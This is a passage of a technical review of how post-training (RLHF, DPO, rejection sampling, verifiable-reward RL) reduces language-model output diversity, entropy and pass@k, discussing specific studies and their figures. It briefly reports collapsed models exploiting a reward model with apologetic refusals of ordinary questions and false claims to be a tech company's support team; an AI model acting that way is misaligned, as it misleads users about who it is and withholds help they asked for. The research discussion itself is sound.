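The researchers also ran a few diversity tests on instruction following, using models from an earlier project called AlpacaFarm, and found no meaningful differences. They suspected that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, didn't work well here, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer responses, which can distort the scores. Another possible reason is that the supervised model had less variety to lose, since it had learned from the outputs of text-davinci-003. The large drop in diversity was found only in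 short summaries.

### A stronger KL penalty made it worse

Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation training with KL penalties of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Diversity fell as the penalty rose, and the summaries generally got worse as well. The fall in diversity was unexpected, because a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the supervised model, which was the more varied of the two.

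The training target can't explain this narrowing. At $\beta=1$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring summary over the other by only 2.7, so the target distribution is close to the supervised model unless the reward gaps are large. A model that ends up much narrower therefore doesn't match the target distribution.

Kirk and colleagues don't explain this result. One possible cause is noise in the KL penalty, which PPO estimates from sampled text. For the same drift from the supervised model, the estimate adds 20 times as much noise to the reward at $\beta=1$ as at $\beta=0.05$. Another possible cause is limited capacity, because the researchers froze the first 80 per cent of the layers to save compute, and a model that can't represent its target may learn a narrow approximation of it. Both explanations are guesses, but the result weakens the suggestion that a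 KL penalty protected text-davinci-003 from collapse, since a larger penalty didn't increase diversity in this experiment.

### The same reward model without PPO

The study also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one that scores highest under the same reward model. Across posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's ordinary ones in both wording and meaning. The reward model's scoring alone therefore doesn't explain why PPO made summaries of different posts more alike.

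GPT-4 compared each system's output with the reference summaries and judged that best-of-16 sampling also produced better summaries than PPO, though PPO did better at instruction following. Best-of-16 sampling is the closest the study comes to preferred-sample finetuning, which aims at the same distribution. But the researchers measured best-of-16's diversity only across inputs, and PPO's large loss of diversity was among outputs for the same input.

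Some arithmetic indicates what per-input measurements might have shown. The entropy of the best-of-16 distribution $q$ is

$$H(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and the KL term is at most 1.84 nats. If the winning summaries are about as likely under the supervised model as ordinary draws, entropy falls by no more than that. For a summary with an invented but plausible entropy of 40 nats, the loss is under 5 per cent, and measures of wording would barely register it.

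The loss in diversity of content could still be large. Suppose the supervised model writes six kinds of summary equally often, each emphasising a different part of the story, and the reward model always scores one kind highest. Best-of-16 sampling would then return that kind whenever it appears among the 16 draws, which happens with probability $1-(5/6)^{16}$, or about 95 per cent of the time. The summaries would still have almost as many different wordings as before. Only an experiment can show whether a real reward model scores one kind highest so consistently.

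### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked diversity throughout the training of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, stories and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt, they drew 16 responses at temperature 0.6 and measured the distance between their embeddings.

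The checkpoints belong to three lines trained from one base model. For the Think line, the developers finetuned the base model on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct line, they further finetuned that model on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including three versions of GPT. Both lines then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in a pair over the rejected one, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. Both ended with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The third line, RL-Zero, consists of six models trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

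The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised finetuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest single loss of diversity came from supervised finetuning, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. In the Think line, the reinforcement learning stage restored a little diversity. So comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference in diversity.

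The 38 per cent figure for Instruct combines two rounds of supervised finetuning. The model lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity in the first round, which was part of the Think line. It then regained 24 points when the developers finetuned it on the broader data with the same loss function. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to the variety of sources, although they note that retraining an already narrowed model could have effects of its own.

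They also write that the Think model lost more diversity than the Instruct model at this stage on all 15 tasks, but their detailed results show two exceptions. The Instruct model was the less diverse of the two on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey stated constraints, and on WildBench, a set of varied user requests.

The order of the stages affects how much loss each one appears to cause, because the first has the most variety to remove. A small loss at DPO therefore doesn't show that DPO is harmless. Of the points that supervised finetuning had left, DPO removed 4 of 38 in the Think line, about a tenth, and 23 of 62 in the Instruct line, more than a third.

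The averages also obscure sharp differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, supervised finetuning lowered the Instruct model's diversity by only 8 points, while DPO lowered it by 48.

Diversity of wording often rose while diversity of meaning fell. For stories, the distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different stories a set contains, fell from about seven to fewer than three for sets of 16. Counting only distinct n-grams would therefore have suggested that training made the stories more varied.

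### Why RL-Zero kept its diversity

RL-Zero's 93 per cent is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it looks, because most of these models had changed little. A model that behaves much like its reference model will naturally keep most of its diversity. The base model answered 56 per cent of the GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, and the six RL-Zero models answered between 50 and 61 per cent. The final Think model reached 93 per cent and the final Instruct model 80. In stories, a GPT judge preferred RL-Zero to the base model only about half the time, though nothing in RL-Zero's training rewarded better writing.

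After a longer training run on code, one RL-Zero model's first-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, rose from under 2 per cent to about 67 per cent. The overall diversity of its programs was slightly higher than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but the diversity of its correct programs was lower (0.071 against 0.123). This reinforcement learning run raised accuracy on HumanEval the most, and it may also have narrowed the range of correct solutions, though the base model solved so few problems that its diversity figure for correct programs is uncertain.

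Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero, may help preserve diversity, but their comparison doesn't isolate that factor. The developers also omitted the penalty from the reinforcement learning stage of the Think and Instruct lines, which finished far less diverse. RL-Zero differs from those lines in having no supervised finetuning or DPO.

None of this tests RLHF as defined here, because the rewards came mostly from checking answers and constraints, not from a model of human preferences. The supervised stages also differ from preferred-sample finetuning, since other models wrote most of the training text. The Olmo results therefore can't show which of the two methods for learning from ratings removes more diversity, though they do show that a training stage's label is a poor guide to how much it removes.

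### Removed errors and real narrowing

Training can reduce a model's diversity by removing its mistakes. If a base model gives four different wrong answers and one right one, training that leaves only the right one lowers every measure of diversity, but few users would object. To separate this effect from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once across all 16 responses and once across only the correct ones.

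The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column shows the fall in diversity among correct responses divided by the fall among all responses.

| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (stated constraints) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
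| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among wrong programs. A comparison of the programs' syntax trees, which ignores variable names, supports this, with correct programs scoring 0.590 for the base model and 0.593 for the final Instruct model. On IFEval, however, most of the lost variety was among responses that met the constraints.

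The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares for IFEval (83 per cent) and mathematics (57 to 64 per cent). For MBPP, it gives 38 per cent as the share due to real narrowing. This conflicts with the paper's detailed figures, and 38 per cent appears to be the share due to removed errors.

Diversity among correct responses can be measured only on problems where at least two of the 16 responses are correct, so the base model's average covers fewer problems than the trained model's, and probably easier ones. Easier problems may have fewer distinct solutions, which would make the comparison understate how much training narrowed the model's outputs.

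Stories and opinions have no set of correct answers to isolate. GPT-4.1-mini chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, which suggests that some of the base model's variety was poor writing, though it is unclear how much. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, the Think model lost 78 per cent of its diversity, which might be the more serious loss for a reader who wants to see several points of view.

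### Temperature and written reasoning

Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1 can widen the gap in diversity between two models. For example, a base model might give two possible answers to a question equally often, while the finetuned model gives them in a ratio of 80 to 20. At temperature 1, the chance that two responses differ is 0.50 for the base model and 0.32 for the finetuned one, so the finetuned model has 64 per cent of the base model's diversity. At temperature 0.6, the base model's split stays even but the finetuned model's becomes 91 to 9, which reduces that figure to 33 per cent.

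Karouzos and colleagues tested how temperature affects the base model and found that its diversity was 11 per cent lower at their setting than at the recommended one. They conclude that temperature can't explain a loss of 62 per cent. The test rules out a large distortion of the base model's score, but it doesn't cover the finetuned models, where a low temperature could make moderate preferences look like collapse.

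The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers removed this reasoning before measuring diversity. Two responses that reach the same answer by different routes could therefore count as near duplicates. The researchers also had the Think models answer without reasoning to test whether the format itself was reducing diversity, and they report that diversity didn't recover.

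Their figures for summarisation conflict with this. When the final Think model answered without reasoning, its diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The news summaries also became much worse, with GPT-4.1-mini preferring 50 per cent of them to the reference summaries, down from 98 per cent. On most other tasks diversity stayed about as low as before, so the conclusion holds outside summarisation, but in summarisation part of the loss depended on how the model wrote its answer.

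### Which stage is to blame

Earlier studies disagree about which stage of training reduces diversity. According to Karouzos et al., O'Mahony et al. (2024) attribute the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, Peeperkorn et al. (2025) attribute the loss in story writing to DPO, and Dang et al. (2025) attribute the loss in reasoning to supervised finetuning.

These findings can all be right. In Olmo 3, the stage that reduced diversity most varied with the data and the task, so someone studying only one pipeline would have attributed the loss to whichever stage had the largest effect there. Preference training has more diversity to remove if supervised finetuning on varied text has left the model with plenty, but the same training may appear to remove almost none after finetuning on the outputs of two similar teacher models.

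Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, give more direct evidence that models' narrow output comes from the finetuning data. They asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label eight attributes of each story, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. They computed the entropy of the labels, so a story retold in different words counted as the same story.

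The first comparison was between base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking a model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, raised diversity but didn't close the gap between base and instruction-tuned models. Developers usually train official instruction-tuned releases on preferences as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervised finetuning.

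In a second set of experiments, Springer and colleagues finetuned models themselves, varying the settings and the amount of data. The better a model fitted the finetuning data, the less varied its stories were. More training examples also reduced diversity. If all the examples come from the same narrow source, adding more mainly teaches the model to imitate that source more exactly. This would also explain why large models lost more diversity, since they can fit the data more closely.

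Preferred-sample finetuning trains a model on text it generated itself. One round of mild selection keeps much of the original variety, so it could reduce diversity by far less than the 62 per cent lost in the Think line, where the model had to learn to imitate two teacher models.

### One reward model, two training methods

A fair comparison needs the same reward model to choose the finetuning samples in one run and to supply PPO's reward in another. Mukobi and colleagues did this with LLaMA 7B, comparing PPO with their method SuperHF, which repeatedly finetunes the model on its own best-scoring responses. They evaluated both methods on about 1,000 prompts that neither had trained on, using a second reward model fitted to human preferences on different prompts.

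PPO and SuperHF both raised the score when starting from an instruction-tuned LLaMA, SuperHF by more, but only SuperHF made significant progress from plain LLaMA. During the search for good settings, 37 per cent of PPO runs diverged. Only 15 per cent of PPO runs ended with a higher reward than they began with, compared with 85 per cent of SuperHF runs. With the best settings for each method, results were about equally stable across 20 random seeds.

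To detect collapse, the researchers used METEOR, a machine translation metric that measures how closely two texts match. They compared pairs of responses to prompts from the same dataset, so the score measures across-input diversity. Two SuperHF runs started from plain LLaMA and differed only in the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model reached the highest reward, but its responses became very similar to each other. With a penalty of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the similarity stayed almost the same as in plain LLaMA.

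The run without a penalty shows that a model can collapse under a purely supervised loss if it keeps training on its own best-scoring samples. Each round of SuperHF is only a single training step, but the effect of selection compounds over many rounds. The problem isn't specific to SuperHF, since without the penalty its loss is the same as that of an earlier method called expert iteration. RAFT (Dong and colleagues, 2023) is a related method that finetunes on a continuing stream of samples using a reward model.

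When models in the study collapsed, some of their responses were apologetic refusals, some included claims to be from a large technology company's support team, and some ended in irrelevant platitudes. A reward model can score all of these highly whatever the question, which is why they reduce diversity across inputs.

SuperHF's KL penalty preserved diversity, but a stronger KL penalty reduced it in Kirk and colleagues' PPO runs. SuperHF includes a forward KL term directly in its supervised loss, while PPO estimates its reverse KL penalty from samples. SuperHF's term should therefore give a less noisy signal, which may explain the different results, but the experiments also differ in task, data and measure of diversity.

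The similarity results compare SuperHF with itself under different penalties. Mukobi and colleagues' main comparison with PPO covered reward, calibration, standard benchmarks and GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 ranked SuperHF highest of eight models when it started from the instruction-tuned model, and ranked both PPO models well below simple supervised baselines. In direct comparisons, though, SuperHF lost to the model finetuned once on the preferred response from each human-labelled pair. These results suggest that finetuning on preferred samples is a competitive way to use ratings. Ranking the methods by diversity would require comparing SuperHF and PPO at the same reward, with several responses per prompt.

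Other well-known comparisons under a learned reward don't fill this gap. AlpacaFarm tested several ways of learning from feedback on instruction following but didn't evaluate output diversity, as Kirk and colleagues point out. Meta trained Llama 2's chat model with rejection sampling and then PPO, so any change in diversity during PPO would show its effect on a model already finetuned on its preferred samples, not the difference between the two methods.

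## What happens to entropy and repeated sampling when answers can be checked?

A fair comparison of the two methods needs to score samples the same way for both. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can do this by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Developers can use the results to pick samples for finetuning, or as a verifiable reward for a policy-gradient algorithm. Neither method then needs a learned reward model, whose errors could distort the comparison. Every correct answer also earns the same reward, so a weak KL penalty can't magnify small differences in score between correct answers.

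The results carry over only partly to human feedback. Sampling noise, rejected samples and repeated rounds should matter in much the same way whatever supplies the reward, but the size of their effects may differ. A mathematics problem usually has one right final answer, whereas a request for a poem has many good responses, which a reward model ranks. Models can also exploit a learned reward. Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that test scores rose throughout training on tasks scored by verifiers, but rose for about 2,100 steps and then fell on tasks scored by a learned reward model.

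### Rejection sampling against policy gradients

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models with several algorithms, using the same checker and the same collection of mathematics problems. One algorithm, a rejection-sampling method called RAFT, is a form of preferred-sample finetuning that uses fresh samples. In each round, the current model answers each of 1,024 problems four times, the checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. A variant, RAFT++, adds two techniques from PPO, which correct for changes in the model since it produced the samples and limit how far each update can go.

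Reinforce, the plain policy gradient, gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline. GRPO subtracts the average of the four answers' rewards from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those four rewards. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
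| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO. But RAFT++ is as much a policy gradient method as it is finetuning, because a policy gradient with 0/1 rewards and no baseline also trains only on correct answers. Plain RAFT is closer to ordinary supervised finetuning, and it did about as well as PPO on Qwen and slightly worse on LLaMA.

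In this comparison, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, which trained only on accepted samples, than under GRPO on both models. Critics of reinforcement learning would expect the opposite. RAFT++ also learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it.

Xiong and colleagues concluded that wrong answers help to keep a model exploring. The cause could also be noise. If a model solves a problem 80 per cent of the time, all four of its answers are correct in 41 per cent of cases. RAFT++ then trains on those answers, which adds noise, while GRPO makes no update. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

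Training on wrong answers can also do harm. When Xiong and colleagues removed problems on which all four answers were wrong, Reinforce improved markedly. With a reward of −1 and no baseline, training on such a problem lowers the probability of every answer the model gave, and there is no correct answer to reinforce. GRPO skips these problems automatically, because each reward equals the average. Also removing the problems with four correct answers gave steadier entropy and final accuracy about equal to GRPO's (56.4 and 28.5 per cent).

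*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives a condition under which every sampled answer becomes less likely, even when some of them are correct. Answers to the same problem often share much of their text, so an update against one can lower the probability of the others. If the wrong answers have large enough gradients, this effect outweighs the direct reinforcement of the correct ones. The lost probability must then go to answers the model didn't sample.

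Rejection sampling does not have to reduce entropy so quickly. RAFT++ normally stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the probability has risen by more than 20 per cent within a round. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise to only about 0.012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit to 28 per cent on the LLaMA model, entropy stabilised and RAFT++ performed better late in training.

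### Entropy spent and reward gained

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a formula linking a model's token entropy $H$ to its test performance $R$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to training runs. As entropy falls towards zero, performance approaches a ceiling of $b-a$. Cui and colleagues concluded that models gain performance by losing entropy and stop improving when none is left.

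According to a summary of the paper from June 2025, the experiments covered 11 open models and three reinforcement learning algorithms, without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain. For a model whose entropy starts at 0.3 nats per token and ends near zero, the formula also gives almost exactly 76 per cent. But $e^H$ is nearly linear over such a small range, so the fit shows little more than that performance rose roughly in proportion to the fall in entropy.

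That correlation doesn't mean a model must lose entropy to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Xiong and colleagues left it out of their tests because the results were too noisy, but the steady rise is still hard to reconcile with the idea that each gain in performance requires a fixed loss of entropy.

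Even a small change in settings can reverse the direction, as when Jin and colleagues raised GRPO's upper limit from 20 to 28 per cent and entropy increased during training. Cui and colleagues' formula describes runs in which nobody intervened to control entropy, and it may hold well there. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate relation of the same form, but the derivation assumes that the fully trained model earns full reward and that the learning rate shrinks on a particular exponential schedule.

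### The tokens behind the fall

For a small update, the change in entropy at one position in the text depends on which tokens gain:

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\big(\log\pi_\theta(v),\,\Delta z_v\big)$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token, $\Delta z_v$ is the change in its logit, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is positive when more likely tokens tend to get larger increases. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. Raising the log odds of the more likely token by 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.24 nats, while lowering them by 0.5 increases it to 0.43.

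Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady fall in entropy. Good answers consist largely of tokens that the model already gives high probability, so rewarding those answers makes the same tokens even more likely. As a check, they restrained updates to the tokens with the highest covariance. The recipe page for the verl training software reports that this gave average gains over GRPO of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one.

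Jin and colleagues likewise identified tokens with positive advantages, meaning those in better-than-average answers, as the main cause of entropy collapse. This fits the rapid fall in entropy under RAFT++, which trains only on such tokens.

But penalties on wrong answers can remove useful options too. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, tracked words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which models often use to begin a new line of reasoning. Under GRPO, the model chose these words much less often at points where they had a low probability. A general entropy bonus didn't bring them back. It made irrelevant words such as "cost" more common, and performance collapsed sooner than without the bonus.

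Important changes can therefore fail to show up in a model's average entropy. Most tokens in a calculation are nearly certain, while a few determine which method the model tries. According to *PEAR* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that most of the benefit of training on verifiable rewards comes from these few high-entropy tokens.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A fall in entropy, like a fall in diversity, can come from lost errors as well as lost alternatives. If $w$ is the probability of a correct response, the entropy over whole responses splits into three parts:

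$$H=H_{\text{right/wrong}}+w\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-w)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first part is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct, and the other two measure the variety among correct and wrong responses. In the five-response example, the reference model has an entropy of 1.57 nats. Removing D and E while keeping the relative probabilities of the good responses reduces it to 1.05. If the model then always answers B, it loses the remaining 1.05 nats with no change in accuracy. Removing errors therefore accounts for about a third of the total drop in entropy, and losing alternative good responses accounts for the other two thirds.

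Neither Cui and colleagues' formula nor Xiong and colleagues' entropy curves separate the loss of alternatives from the removal of errors. RAFT++ may have lost more alternatives than GRPO, or it may have removed errors sooner, since its accuracy also rose faster at first. Its later slowdown suggests that it lost something useful, but only a count of distinct correct solutions could confirm that.

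### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, and researchers average this over a test set.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. After training, the model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

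| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |

The trained model does far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at $k=5$. With many attempts, pass@k mainly measures how many problems a model can solve at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in mathematics, code and problems with pictures. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems at $k=128$ than the same model after reinforcement learning. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

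A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are less likely in code, where a program must pass a set of tests, and the coding results showed the same crossing.

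Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which improved its pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's. Jin and colleagues also found a loose connection between entropy and pass@64. Over the course of training, the rank correlation between the two was 0.59 on one mathematics competition, 0.13 on another and −0.32 on a test of instruction following. A higher temperature spreads probability over outputs that are still reasonably likely, which won't help much if the right approach has become very rare.

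However, pass@k does not measure how varied a model's correct solutions are. For a single problem it depends only on the success rate, so a model that uses three correct methods scores the same as one that uses a single method and succeeds equally often. A fall in pass@k means that the model has become less likely to solve some problems, but pass@k can stay the same while the model loses most of its alternative solutions.

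The falls in pass@k that Yue and colleagues measured also can't come from the target distribution. With 0/1 rewards, the tilted and filtered distributions both raise the success rate on every problem the reference model can sometimes solve, so pass@k should rise at every $k$. Training must therefore have failed to reach the target distribution on the harder problems. One likely reason is that these problems give little signal. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a round of eight samples contains a correct answer only about 8 per cent of the time, while updates from easier problems keep changing the parameters the model uses to solve it.

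### The dispute over new abilities

Yue and colleagues concluded more broadly that reinforcement learning doesn't give a model new reasoning abilities but makes it use existing ones more efficiently. Their base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. They also argued that the base model already contains the trained model's lines of reasoning, because it gives them high probability. They tested this on only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

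A theorem by Wu and colleagues (2025), restated by Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) in *SAGE*, supports the pessimistic view. Under the theorem, a correct response too rare to detect under the reference model remains too rare after training. But the theorem assumes a limited number of samples, and the objective sets no such limit. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the success rate under the tilted distribution at $\beta=0.1$ would be about 2 per cent, though the model would need to find the solution during training.

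More recent work treats the loss of pass@k as avoidable. Lee and colleagues achieved higher pass@1 and pass@256 than standard training by changing the distribution that the KL penalty pulls the model towards. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) agree in *The Choice of Divergence* that pass@k often falls under standard training, but they improved both pass@k and pass@1 by using a different divergence. These results weaken the claim that training with verifiable rewards must narrow the range of problems a model can solve, although beating another trained model at $k=256$ is easier than beating the base model.

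Longer training can cause a worse failure, in which accuracy itself drops. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reported that this happened abruptly late in training, under five training recipes and in two model families. Two of the recipes included a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They also used prompts to test whether the models had merely stopped using redundant methods, and found that distinct methods had become increasingly inaccessible too.

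Huang, Xu and Li prove that a fixed KL penalty can't guarantee variety if one method earns sufficiently more reward than the next best. But if two methods are equally reliable, the target distribution under the penalty keeps them in their original proportions, so a collapse onto one of them must come from the training process.

### Pass@k after finetuning on correct samples

Finetuning on filtered correct samples could lower pass@k for the same reasons, but neither Xiong and colleagues nor Yue and colleagues tested this. Yue and colleagues found that a model finetuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every $k$. Those solutions introduced methods from outside the model, which its own correct samples can't do.

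Filtering also gives easy problems more weight in training. If developers keep every correct answer from a fixed number of attempts, a problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time has 45 times as much weight as one it solves 2 per cent of the time. The policy gradient has the same bias, so this gives no reason to expect supervised finetuning to better preserve performance on hard problems. Developers can reduce the imbalance by sampling hard problems more often and keeping an equal number of answers to each problem.

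Reusing samples may add to the loss of diversity. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four GRPO updates per batch of samples. Extra updates raised the reward on training problems but improved average accuracy on the mathematics tests by less than 1 per cent, and average pass@64 fell. Finetuning for several passes over a stored set of correct answers reuses samples even more. A single round of light finetuning should be safer, because it changes the model less and never trains on samples from a model whose outputs have already narrowed.

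### Entropy during RLHF

Entropy also falls when a learned preference model supplies much of the reward. Shen and colleagues used PPO to train models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters on a broad mix of tasks. Verifiers scored responses on some tasks, and a reward model scored the rest by comparing each response with a known answer or with the best of several samples from the supervised model. The entropy of responses declined throughout training.

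Creative writing and role-play kept higher entropy than mathematics, coding and logic. But a story leaves more choices open at each word even before training, so this doesn't show that creative tasks lost less entropy. The training prompts also affected entropy. When Shen and colleagues dropped the new prompts with the highest reward scores and began training with mathematics and code, entropy ended higher on creative tasks and lower on checkable ones than in their baseline run. Both runs used PPO, so the algorithm can't explain the difference.

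They also found that RLHF performed only about as well as drawing five responses from the supervised model and keeping the one their reward model ranked highest. The best-of-5 distribution is at most 0.81 nats from the supervised model, however long the responses are, which is a small distance. Best-of-5 sampling might therefore have matched RLHF's quality while losing less entropy, but Shen and colleagues didn't measure how varied its responses were.

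## How much of the narrowing comes from the raters and the reward model?

Entropy and pass@k can fall even when a program checks the answers instead of human raters, so human preferences can't be the whole cause of narrowing. But raters and the reward model can both add to it. Raters may consistently prefer one kind of response, in which case a narrower model partly reflects their preferences. The reward model may also score some responses too high, so that training favours them even though no rater did. Both problems affect RLHF and preferred-sample finetuning, but the two methods amplify them by different amounts.

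### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that mode collapse begins in the preference data. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process, so raters may choose the more conventional of two equally good responses. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they use a pretrained model's log-probability of a text to measure how typical it is. The reward then has two parts:

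$$r(x,y)=u(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the response's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the tilted distribution, the optimum of KL-penalised RLHF, gives

$$p_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

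The last factor is the same for all equally good responses, so among them the target is the reference distribution raised to the power $\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescaled, which shifts probability toward the more common ones. In the five-response example, the reference model gives B 2.2 times as often as A. If both are equally good and $\alpha=\beta$, then $\gamma=2$ and the ratio in the target is $2.2^2$, or about 4.8. Without the bias, the ratio would stay at 2.2 for every $\beta$.

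*Verbalized Sampling* measures the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised a response's odds of getting the higher rating by 42 to 47 per cent.

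Of two equally correct responses, though, the more probable one may also be clearer or better organised, and raters have good reason to reward that. A second test in the paper didn't control for quality at all. It found that five pretrained models gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs across four preference datasets, in one of which GPT-4 had supplied the preferences.

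The measured $\alpha$ also doesn't fit directly into the formula for $\gamma$, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. At $\beta=0.05$, using 0.57 directly gives $\gamma=12.4$, and the model would produce almost nothing but the most typical response. If raters respond to the average per token, the exponent for a response of $T$ tokens is $1+\alpha/(\beta T)$. For 100 tokens that is 1.11, which raises the ratio of B to A only from 2.2 to 2.4. So the measurement supports a real but possibly mild bias in long responses. The bias could be severe in answers of a few words, if the same $\alpha$ holds there.

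### How selected samples inherit the bias

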